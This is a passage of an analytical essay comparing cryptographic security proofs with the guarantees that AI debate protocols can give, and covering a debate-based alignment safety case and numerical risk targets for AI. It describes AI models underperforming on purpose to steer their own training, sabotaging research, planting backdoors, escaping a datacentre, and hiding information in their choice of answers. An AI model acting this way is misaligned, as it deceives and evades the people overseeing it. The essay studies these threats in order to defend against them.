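Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes criticized the use of such proofs in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004. They objected that authors advertised loose reductions as guarantees for real products without calculating the numbers. In a sequel, they did the calculation for the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits and has a security proof based on factoring. With a 768-bit modulus, the theorem guaranteed security only against attackers with far less than one step of computing time.

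We often can't tell whether a loss reflects a real weakness. Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang found in 2003 that adding a single bit to each message before hashing makes the proof for Full Domain Hash almost tight. Koblitz and Menezes doubted that one bit could make much difference to an actual forger. If they are right, the 7,000-bit key compensates for a limitation of the proof, and a 3,072-bit key is fine.

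But Menezes, with Sanjit Chatterjee and Palash Sarkar, later described a case where the loss matched an attack, in *Another Look at Tightness* (2011). The case involves codes that authenticate messages with a secret key. A security proof for one user extends to many users if the reduction guesses which one the attacker will target, but the guarantee weakens by a factor equal to the number of users. An attacker can gain this same factor by collecting the codes for one message from 2²⁰ users and trying keys until one produces any of those codes. With 80-bit keys, that takes about 2⁶⁰ attempts instead of 2⁸⁰.

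Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood the purpose of theoretical research. Defenders of loose proofs also point out that a reduction shows there is no shortcut around the hard problem when keys are long enough, and that later work often tightens the reduction, as Coron's did. These are good reasons to publish a loose proof, but they don't help someone choose a key length. Both sides need the loss stated to do that, as concrete security already required.

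### Records as measurements

Even with a tight proof, a scheme's security depends on how hard the underlying problem is. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so cryptographers estimate its difficulty from the best known attacks. SciTechDaily quotes Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that factored an 829-bit number in 2020, as saying that setting factoring records regularly is necessary for updating recommended key sizes.

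The 829-bit record stood for six years before two larger numbers were factored in September 2026. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, credits Eric Lu with factoring RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, on 3 September. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with help from the AI model Claude. That article also credits an AI agent with a part in Lu's record, but Scientific American reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI.

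Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit key has 74 bits of security. The same formula gives about 72 bits for 829-bit keys, 75 for 896 and 80 for 1,024. By this estimate, the new 862-bit record took roughly seven times as much work as the 829-bit record from 2020. Factoring a 1,024-bit key, which some old systems still use, would take 30 times as much work as the new record.

The gap is much larger for the 2,048-bit keys in common use. *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort* (Green, 2026), an analysis that AI models carried out under Matthew Green's direction, estimates that breaking one would take about 2³⁵ times the work of the largest public factorization. For P-256, a widely used elliptic curve with 256-bit keys, the ratio is about 2⁶⁹. Green warns that these ratios do not forecast how much work an attack would take. They hold only if attackers keep using the known algorithms,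 and that assumption came into doubt in the autumn of 2026.

### Hardness assumptions that failed

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI models refuted in October, held that solving satisfiability problems with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some δ above zero. It didn't specify δ, so it never implied a minimum time for any given problem. The refutation doesn't imply a speed-up for one either. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, write the new running time as

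2^(C × n ln ln n / √(ln n)),

where the constant C is hidden by the O-notation. If C is 2, the algorithm beats trying all 2ⁿ assignments only when n exceeds about 10³². If C is 3, n has to exceed about 10¹²⁶. They then traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas in which the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables. There, the proof guarantees an improvement only if the number of variables and clauses together has more than a billion binary digits.

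Even the asymptotic consequences are modest. Theorists had used the hypothesis to derive lower bounds for hundreds of other problems. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict.

A group in Bochum used the refutation to attack elliptic curves. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that the group's preprint from late October gives an algorithm that finds discrete logarithms on curves with b-bit keys in expected time 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))). The best earlier general methods took about 2^(b/2) steps, or 2¹²⁸ for P-256. The preprint gives no concrete step count for P-256, and the formula allows almost any number because it leaves a constant unspecified.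 The table writes this constant as C and uses base-2 logarithms.

| C | Steps for P-256 | Key length above which the algorithm beats 2^(b/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2⁷⁶ | 2 bits |
| 1 | 2¹⁵² | 65,536 bits |
| 2 | 2³⁰⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ bits |

A well-funded attacker could probably break P-256 if C = 1/2, but if C = 1, the new algorithm is slower than the old one at every key length in use.

On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed further discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography. The agencies gave no technical details but said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified systems to move faster to algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Valsorda noticed that the agency's list of methods to look for included P-256 and other 256-bit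 curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384 (2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). He inferred that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. On 6 December, Johnson reported that the companies had said the public was in no immediate danger (2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*).

Cook relays a rumour that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. Unlike the Bochum result, this would immediately give a number. P-256 would drop from 128 bits to 85, reducing the computation needed for an attack by a factor of several trillion, and P-384 would provide the 128 bits that people expected from P-256. Cook roughly estimates that an 85-bit attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. The rumour is unconfirmed, but it is more useful for planning than the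 published theorem would be, because it includes the constant.

Designers of some deployed proof systems relied on a conjecture even more directly. These systems produce short cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly, mainly for blockchains. The verifier samples positions in a long encoded message, and the number of samples it needs depends on how far a cheat's message must be from any valid one. For a code that makes the data four times longer, an optimistic conjecture let designers assume that a cheat's message would be wrong at almost three quarters of the positions. Each sample would then miss the cheat about one time in four, which adds 2 bits of security, so 64 samples would give 128 bits. Theorists had proved only that the message would be wrong at about half the positions, in which case each sample adds 1 bit and the same 64 samples give 64 bits.

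Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved the conjecture in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (2025). They proposed slightly weaker versions that their counterexamples don't affect, so the true security of 64 samples may still be close to 128 bits, but only 64 bits are proven. Guan and colleagues cite aggressive assumptions as one reason to prefer rewinding.

### When 40 bits are enough

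Guan and colleagues treat an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ as adequate, though it would be far too high for an encryption key. The difference is whether the defender can count and limit the attempts. A cash machine can protect an account with a four-digit code, about 13 bits, because it keeps the card after three wrong tries, which leaves a thief a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code. A thief who could copy the card's data and test codes at home could try all 10,000 in a fraction of a second.

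In a rewindable proof, a cheating AI likewise gets one attempt per run, and the verifier sees every failure. The developer would notice the rejections long before an attempt was likely to succeed.

In most deployed proof systems, the prover works offline, deriving the "random" checks from a hash of its own message, so that it can publish a proof for anyone to verify later. This also lets a cheating prover try messages in private until one passes. At 10¹⁸ attempts a second, that search would take about a microsecond against 40 bits of security, about two weeks against 80 bits, and around 10 trillion years against 128 bits.

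Debates between AI systems may not fit the observed case, even though the judge sees every argument presented. Human judges make some predictable mistakes, and an AI that has learned to predict them can search offline for arguments that exploit them. It could consider a million arguments internally, simulate the judge's reaction to each, and present only the most misleading one. Fresh random numbers prevent this in a rewindable proof because the AI can't predict which answers the verifier will check, but they don't prevent it when the weakness is in the judgement itself.

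### What debate can borrow

Stating the constants is the easiest of cryptography's practices for debate theory to copy. With the constants filled in, the proof for doubly-efficient debate required 20 million human answers for one question. Retuning the same proof cut that number by a factor of 130 without any new experiments, which is the kind of improvement Coron made for Full Domain Hash.

Developers can also compare debate protocols by their tightness, much as engineers compare Full Domain Hash with PSS. A cryptographer would describe the factors that multiply the equilibrium error in prover-estimator debate as losses of 22 bits in the halving example and 15 bits in the 12-way example. Repeating the later protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes almost all of this loss but requires more computing and judging.

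An equivalent of the factoring records is harder to find for debate. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, and a forged signature counts as a forgery because it passes a fixed test. A break in debate is a false answer that the judge accepts, and nobody can tell when this has happened on the questions for which people most need debate. Researchers can use questions with known answers instead, but then they have to argue that the results also apply to questions without them.

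Factoring also has a natural scale, the length of the number. Attackers factor progressively longer numbers, and a formula that fits the computation used in past records extends to keys that nobody can break yet. Debate has no single measure of difficulty that would connect a test on short arguments to the error rate on long ones. The constants K and ρ come closest, but they depend on how the debaters or the instructions divide up a question, and nobody has measured them for a large set of realistic tasks.

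The public record of people trying to win debates dishonestly is also tiny compared with the research on breaking cryptography. Mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and Green counts 2,877 pieces of research on attacking the main public-key assumptions. Even after all this work, the estimate for P-256 may now be wrong by 43 bits.

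When an estimate turns out too optimistic, a cryptographer can usually recommend a longer key or a different algorithm. A developer who relies on debate can add repetitions or judges, but still has to find and correct any misconception the judges share.

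## From an error rate to a limit on harm

A bound on how often a debate-trained system is wrong does not establish how much damage its wrong answers could do. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) examined this question for one imagined deployment in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They describe what a developer would have to show, and rely on future research where current techniques fall short.

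### A research agent in an offline datacentre

The system is a language-model agent that helps an AI company with its own research and is slightly better than people at this work. Developers send it questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days, such as how another agent should store its working context. The agent works on them for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy, which can't run code, discusses research ideas with the staff. It needs a separate argument, because it could mislead or manipulate the people it talks to.

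The safety case for the agent rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. In this setting, a system with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues treat each of the four claims as true or false, but would prefer to use probabilities in a real safety case. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only a 66% chance that all four were true. For 99% confidence in the whole argument, each claim would need about a 99.75% chance.

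### Exploration hacking

Claim 1 concerns the equilibrium error α, the most that either debater could still gain by changing strategy. The safety case needs an upper limit on α. In the earlier 12-way example of prover-estimator debate, α must be below about 3 in 10 million to add no more than 1 percentage point to the error rate. With the repeated version of the later protocol, an α of 1% would be small enough.

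Developers can see when rewards stop rising, but this is weak evidence of equilibrium. Reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour only after the model has tried it and earned a reward. Suppose Bob can refute a certain kind of false argument but uses the refutation in only one debate in a billion. Over ten million training debates, there is a 99% chance that he never uses it. Training then can't reinforce it, and the reward curve looks the same as if Bob had nothing left to learn.

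A model is exploration hacking when it does this strategically to influence what training teaches it. For example, a debater might hold back good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to underperform on chosen tasks. They found that further reinforcement learning could fail to recover the hidden abilities, although monitoring could detect these simple cases.

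Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob harder against her. If her reward drops, α was at least as large as Bob's gain. If nothing changes, she may be playing well, or Bob may be holding back too. The test gives a lower limit on α, but the safety case needs an upper limit. Their other ideas include looking inside the network for signs that unexplored strategies would earn more reward. They don't know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch".

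Training could also fall short without any strategic behaviour. The sketch's evidence that training can find the equilibrium comes from games small enough that every situation can be listed in a table, which is impossible for debates in natural language. The 12-way example needs six rounds, but Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays and the exchange breaks down after a few turns.

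Irving's new organisation, Resolution, which Pfau also helped to found, plans to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves. It also plans to use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. Even if this works, a developer would still need to measure α for a particular system.

### Mistakes measured against an ideal debate

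Claim 2 needs a limit on wrong answers to questions that people can't check, so Buhl and colleagues compare the system with an imaginary process, M. M follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and asks a simulated human judge about each one. It would take far too much computation to run. The system's error rate is at most the share of questions on which it disagrees with M, plus the share on which M is wrong.

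If their conditions hold, the prover-estimator theorems limit disagreement with M, but no theorem limits how often M is wrong. Some true claims may rest on experience that is hard to turn into an argument, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising. A false claim may also survive if a debater changes a term's meaning between subclaims, because a judge who sees only one subclaim can't notice the change. Cross-examination catches this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

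A developer could estimate M's error rate by running trial debates in mathematics, where people can check the answers, but that estimate might not hold for AI research. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists problems the institute wants researchers to work on, including how to bound the error of oversight methods. In the same 2026 interview, Irving said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that such methods would work for a superintelligent model.

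### Questions that people get wrong

Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but shared misconceptions don't. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods worked. They found that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so an error rate measured with today's models could be too low for later ones.

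Researchers at UK AISI have proposed a way to allow for human errors in unknown places. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a share h of questions (the post writes ε). The debate then gets an extra rule:

1. Bob chooses which questions to flag, up to a share h of all questions.
2. Whenever the debate relies on a human answer to a flagged question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.
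3. Alice has to win anyway.

If Alice's argument survives every set of changes Bob could make, it also survives the mistakes people actually make, as long as there are no more than assumed. This is close to the robustness condition β used in the proofs without a trusted debater. This reasoning assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

The value of h depends on which questions it covers. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet. Trained debaters may steer nearly every dispute towards a strange kind of question that makes up only 0.5% of that ordinary set. People could misjudge all the questions of that kind and still be wrong on no more than 1% of the set. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring h on the questions that trained debaters ask, but then needs evidence about how well people answer those.

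One reader asked how anyone could measure h when the true answers are unknown. The reply suggested two methods. If a larger team with more time and expertise gives better answers, the developer can compare its answers with the judges'. Otherwise, the developer can raise h until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. A value chosen the second way reflects how cautious the developer can be while the system still makes useful progress, and is not an estimate of how often people are wrong.

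The same reader pointed out that the judgements relevant to any one question may be a tiny share of all possible judgements. Bob could then flag all the relevant ones, and the protocol would be safe but of little use, because an honest Alice would lose unless she could prove her case without human judgement.

### Retraining during deployment

A system that was at equilibrium in training may face unfamiliar questions once people use it, or may behave well only when its inputs look like training. To support claim 3, Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the system during deployment. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developer updates the model after every k steps. If the system gets worse, it can do damage until the updates correct it.

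The cost of these lapses stays small in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much. Over T decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is of order

L × k × √T + L × ε′ × T,

where L is the most that any single decision can cost. The first term covers the time the system takes to adapt, and the second covers the mistakes that remain at equilibrium.

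Suppose a system makes a million decisions that can each cost up to £10, is updated after every 100 decisions (k = 100), and has an error rate ε′ of 10⁻⁴. The second term of the bound, which comes from the error rate, is then £1,000. The first term, which comes from adaptation, is £1 million if the hidden constant is 1. That is a tenth of the most the system could lose. The error rate contributes more than adaptation only after (k/ε′)² decisions, which is a trillion here. In a shorter deployment, updating the model more often would improve the bound more than halving the error rate would.

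A developer can choose k and perhaps estimate L, but nobody knows the hidden constant for a real system. Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* notes that the standard training method satisfies a bound of this kind for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. For neural networks, theorists can usually prove very little. The developer would also need evidence that the agent can't switch off the training, and that the debates used for retraining still reward correct answers.

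### How many bad actions it takes

For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as the move a skilled saboteur would choose, then ask how many such moves, Z, would cause an unacceptable outcome. The agent could try to send out a false paper, hide malicious code in its output or escape from the datacentre. To make it harder for a false paper to get through, a "checker" version of the model debates the paper's accuracy n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

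But a paper that exploits a misconception shared by the judges could pass all n debates as easily as one. The sketch leaves the value of Z to threat modelling, in which experts work through possible attacks.

The last step compares Z with the expected number of bad actions. Suppose a 12-hour run involves 10,000 actions, ε is 10⁻⁴ and sabotage requires ten bad actions. The agent takes one bad action per run on average. If errors occur independently, the chance that a run contains ten or more is about one in 9 million. At one run a day, that would happen about once in 25,000 years.

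An agent could have the same average error rate but commit no bad actions in nine runs and ten in the tenth. At one run a day, it would sabotage a paper every ten days. If errors are not independent, the average guarantees only that a run has at most a 10,000 × ε/Z chance of Z or more bad actions, which is 10% here. The argument in the sketch therefore needs the limit ε to hold within every run, but the prover-estimator theorems bound an average over questions.

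Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to spread sabotage over several runs. Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the agent might still coordinate without communicating, because they are the same model and may reason alike.

### Random and chosen errors

The same problem arises when a few outputs matter far more than the rest. Suppose a system produces a million outputs, of which 100 are critical, and has an error rate of 10⁻⁴, so it makes 100 mistakes. If the mistakes fall at random, there is about a 1% chance that at least one critical output is wrong. If the system can recognise the critical outputs and chooses where to make its mistakes, it can get all 100 wrong.

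Between these extremes, the damage depends on how well the system can narrow down which outputs are critical. The table assumes that the system spreads its 100 mistakes evenly over a group of outputs that includes all the critical ones.

| Outputs in the group | Critical outputs it gets wrong, on average |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 |

If critical outputs make up a share c of the total, their error rate can be as high as ε/c. To keep the chance of any critical mistake below 1% wherever the mistakes fall, the developer still needs an overall error rate of about one in 100 million, the same as when all million answers were critical. Reducing the error rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ would make Bob's circuit in the prover-estimator theorem 100 million times larger.

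A bound that holds for every question is much more useful here. Suppose a repeated debate catches each false claim with 99% probability, as in the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Even if the system got all 100 critical outputs wrong, only about one would get through on average. This result requires an honest Bob, judges who don't make mistakes on the disputed points, and a full set of debates on each critical output before anyone acts on it.

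Errors can also cluster where human checks are weakest, even if the system has no harmful goal. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

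### Limiting the damage from chosen errors

The most direct response is to use the system only where no small group of outputs can do serious harm. It then matters much less if the system chooses where to make its mistakes, because the regret bound is calculated as if every mistake caused the maximum loss, L. If each of the million outputs could cost at most £10, the 100 mistakes would cost at most £1,000 wherever they fell. If one critical output could cost £1 billion, L would be £1 billion and the bound would be too large to be useful.

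Buhl and colleagues concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't operate in low-stakes settings. They hope that early systems, used under careful conditions, could do enough safety research to help with later ones. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when judging more serious errors, in which case most of the errors that get through would be harmless. For example, if the judges caught all but one in 1,000 of the wrong critical outputs, an average of 0.1 would get through instead of 100. Nobody has measured this relationship for the kind of research in the sketch. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) developed tests for a similar setting, in which AI models act as assistants inside an AI lab.

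UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response takes effect alone. If five copies answer a question and each is wrong independently with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the chance that at least three are wrong is about one in 100 billion. But copies of one model that deliberately fail on the same critical question will fail together, so the majority will be wrong as often as a single copy.

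Companies face the same difficulty when they combine research papers. If ten papers each support the safety of a new model, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues use a similar example, without these figures, and conclude that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence. Three of the four people who wrote the sketch also co-wrote that paper, so they now see a serious gap in using debate to assess a body of safety research.

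### Correct answers that serve another aim

An AI system can also do harm without making a mistake. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can win honestly while selecting evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about the cause that the debate never tested.

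The simplest model is a search for any correct entry in a list that contains several. The searcher can signal "yes" by looking more often in one half of the list and "no" by looking more often in the other. It always returns a correct entry, but the entry's location carries information about something else.

The paper's theorems cover only the narrower case mentioned earlier, in which a debater in doubly-efficient debate leaks information by slightly shifting its stated probabilities. A shift Δ below 1/(16d) hardly affects the debater's chance of winning. Since d is about 150 times K, this limit is about 1/2,400 when K = 1. Conveying a hidden yes-or-no fact takes about 1/Δ² rounds if the unstated constant factor is 1, which is around 5.8 million rounds at that limit.

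Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a consistent drift over the last W rounds. Their guarantee then covers shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so W must exceed 256 before it covers any shift that the original protocol lets through. The judge has to check all W rounds instead of one, which could require a very large number of human answers, since a single check may need millions.

This countermeasure doesn't detect selective use of true evidence, because each stated probability can be exactly right. Selection can also convey information much faster. A debater that picks one of 1,024 equally good arguments can convey 10 bits, enough to answer ten yes-or-no questions.

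In the sketch's setting, the concern is that an agent steers the company while giving good research advice, which an error rate of zero would not rule out. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes a model that gives only reasonable answers but never mentions one promising line of research, or gradually leaves openings in the company's code for later backdoors.

Pfau and UK AISI propose making the system choose at random among good answers, which the institute calls unexploitable search. Suppose each of 1,000 questions has 100 equally good answers, one of which advances a hidden aim, and the system must give 50 such answers to achieve that aim. If it chooses freely, it can give 1,000. If it chooses at random, it gives ten on average, and its chance of reaching 50 is below one in a billion billion. Randomising helps less if many of the good answers advance the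 aim. If half of them do, the system gives about 500 even when it chooses at random.

Training a system to choose this way is also hard. A standard method rewards a model for varying its answers as much as possible while keeping its score high, but Pfau considers this intractable for text and code, where the number of possible answers is enormous. He hopes instead for a training game in which a limited set of tests can't distinguish the system's choices from random ones. UK AISI's 2025 agenda lists a formal definition of unexploitable search and experiments on it as open problems.

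## The numbers regulators and developers ask for, and what testing can show

An error rate of one in 10,000 may be excellent for one use of AI and dangerously high for another, so someone has to set a target for each use. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and industrial machinery have published numerical targets for decades. Most AI rules and company policies instead use ordered categories such as "low" and "moderate".

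### Targets in aviation, nuclear power and industry

For large passenger aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration wants any system failure that would cause a catastrophe to have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The number is based on historical accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those caused by the aircraft's own systems. Regulators therefore allowed new designs one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of that allowance.

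The manufacturer argues from the failure rates of parts that a new aircraft meets the 10⁻⁹ figure, rather than measuring it directly. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The argument depends on that independence as much as on the measured rates.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000. Here too, operators argue by calculation that they meet these figures. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactor cores in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000. The comparison is rough because some of those reactors had designs that the US never licensed. Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*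 that nuclear regulators want an explicit analysis of uncertainty, not just a single estimate.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The units of their failure targets depend on whether the system acts only occasionally, like an emergency shut-off valve, or all the time.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
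|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers calculate these rates mainly for hardware, which fails at random as it wears out. Software instead fails when it meets a situation that its designers got wrong, and it fails the same way every time. Aviation regulators require more demanding development and checking of software when a fault could do more damage, but they don't ask for a failure probability. IEC 61508 treats design faults in a similar way. An AI system's mistakes are much more like design faults than wear, so even the industries with the strictest numerical requirements have no established way to calculate a rate for this kind of failure.

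Navaie argues that the aviation figure shouldn't become a target for AI alignment, because researchers lack accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. But he thinks that, as in aviation, worse and less reversible failures should require stronger evidence.

A target for AI would also need a unit. If a system gives a million answers a year, a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per answer means about one catastrophe a year, which is a million times higher than a rate of 10⁻⁶ per year.

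### What AI rules and companies ask for

The EU comes closest to requiring a numerical risk estimate. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can show that they comply with the safety rules in the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but may do so in words. The code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a probability of "unlikely" with a "high" impact, and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

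The company must also define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, and explain why staying within them makes the risk acceptable. Adding risk estimates is optional, so the company could comply by using a tier such as "can help a novice make a known weapon" without calculating how likely an attack is. The code does require a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. It also lists techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as one example of a safety measure. A debate theorem with good constants could count as one of these, but the code doesn't require a company to use one.

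US state laws require less. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish their risk thresholds and summarise their assessments, but the law doesn't set an acceptable probability of such harm or require developers to estimate how likely it is. New York's legislature first voted to ban the release of models that create an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm, also without specifying a number. The governor then negotiated a version closer to California's.

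Company frameworks mostly use capability thresholds too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU code's requirement for measurable thresholds. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes typical practice as comparing test results with a capability threshold, without estimating the actual risk. xAI's August 2025 framework did set some numerical limits, such as requiring its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted queries in a test. This limit applies to the error rate on a chosen set of prompts. Converting that rate into a probability of harm would require knowing who sends such queries and what they do with the answers.

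Anthropic has published the most detailed series of risk estimates, all in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

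These ratings show the direction of change, but they are hard to calculate with. The August report splits the risk from misalignment into several terms and treats each as a product of three factors: roughly, how likely a kind of misalignment is, how much harm it could do, and how likely the company is to miss it or fail to stop it. It rates most of these factors in words. Suppose "low" could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. A chain of three events, each with a "low" probability given the ones before, would have a probability between one in a billion and one in 1,000. A regulator might accept the lower risk but not the higher one.

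Verbal ratings also make disagreements harder to settle. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a "very low" risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the independent evaluator METR, concludes that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that rating. By August the rating was "low", and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in it because its best task-based tests had saturated, with models now scoring near the top. The company also revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier. A more precise original estimate wouldn't have helped, because the estimate relied on the classifier working.

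AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, reported that experts at a meeting it organised favoured quantitative risk tiers where modelling is possible and systematic qualitative modelling where it isn't. This seems reasonable, but testing can supply the numbers only at the less demanding end of the scale.

### How many clean tests a number needs

Suppose a system fails independently with probability p on each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

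3/n.

By the rule of three, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator then needs about 4.7 million trials.

The table applies the rule to the research agent in the debate safety case, whose questions take a person 5 to 15 days to answer. The assumptions are that an expert needs 10 working days to check an answer and that a year has 250 working days.

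| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Expert time for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,200 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 120,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 12 million years |

A company could do what the first row requires. It might also manage the second if checking an answer were 100 times faster than producing it, as it can be for a computer program with good tests.

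For the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this case for software in 1993. They also showed that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one half. A year without failure therefore supports a confident prediction about the next week but not about the next decade.

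In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion for life-critical software. They considered having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. The reliability calculation then depends on the versions failing independently, and they argued that testing for independence at such low failure rates is as infeasible as testing the reliability itself. Developers who want to use several AI models to check each other face the same problem.

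AI has a big advantage over aircraft in testing because it is easy to copy. A million copies running in parallel would complete 340,000 years of operation in about four months. But the rule counts only trials in which somebody would have noticed a failure. If evaluators notice each failure with probability d, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so catching only half the failures doubles it. If the judges share a misconception that completely hides one type of failure, d is zero for that type, and no number of trials can bound how often it occurs.

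The rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet in use. A million random questions would probably miss a failure that occurs only on one rare kind of question, and a model that chooses where to fail could pick that kind. A theorem might cover cases that no test reaches, but only if its assumptions hold for the system.

### Holding the error rate to a target

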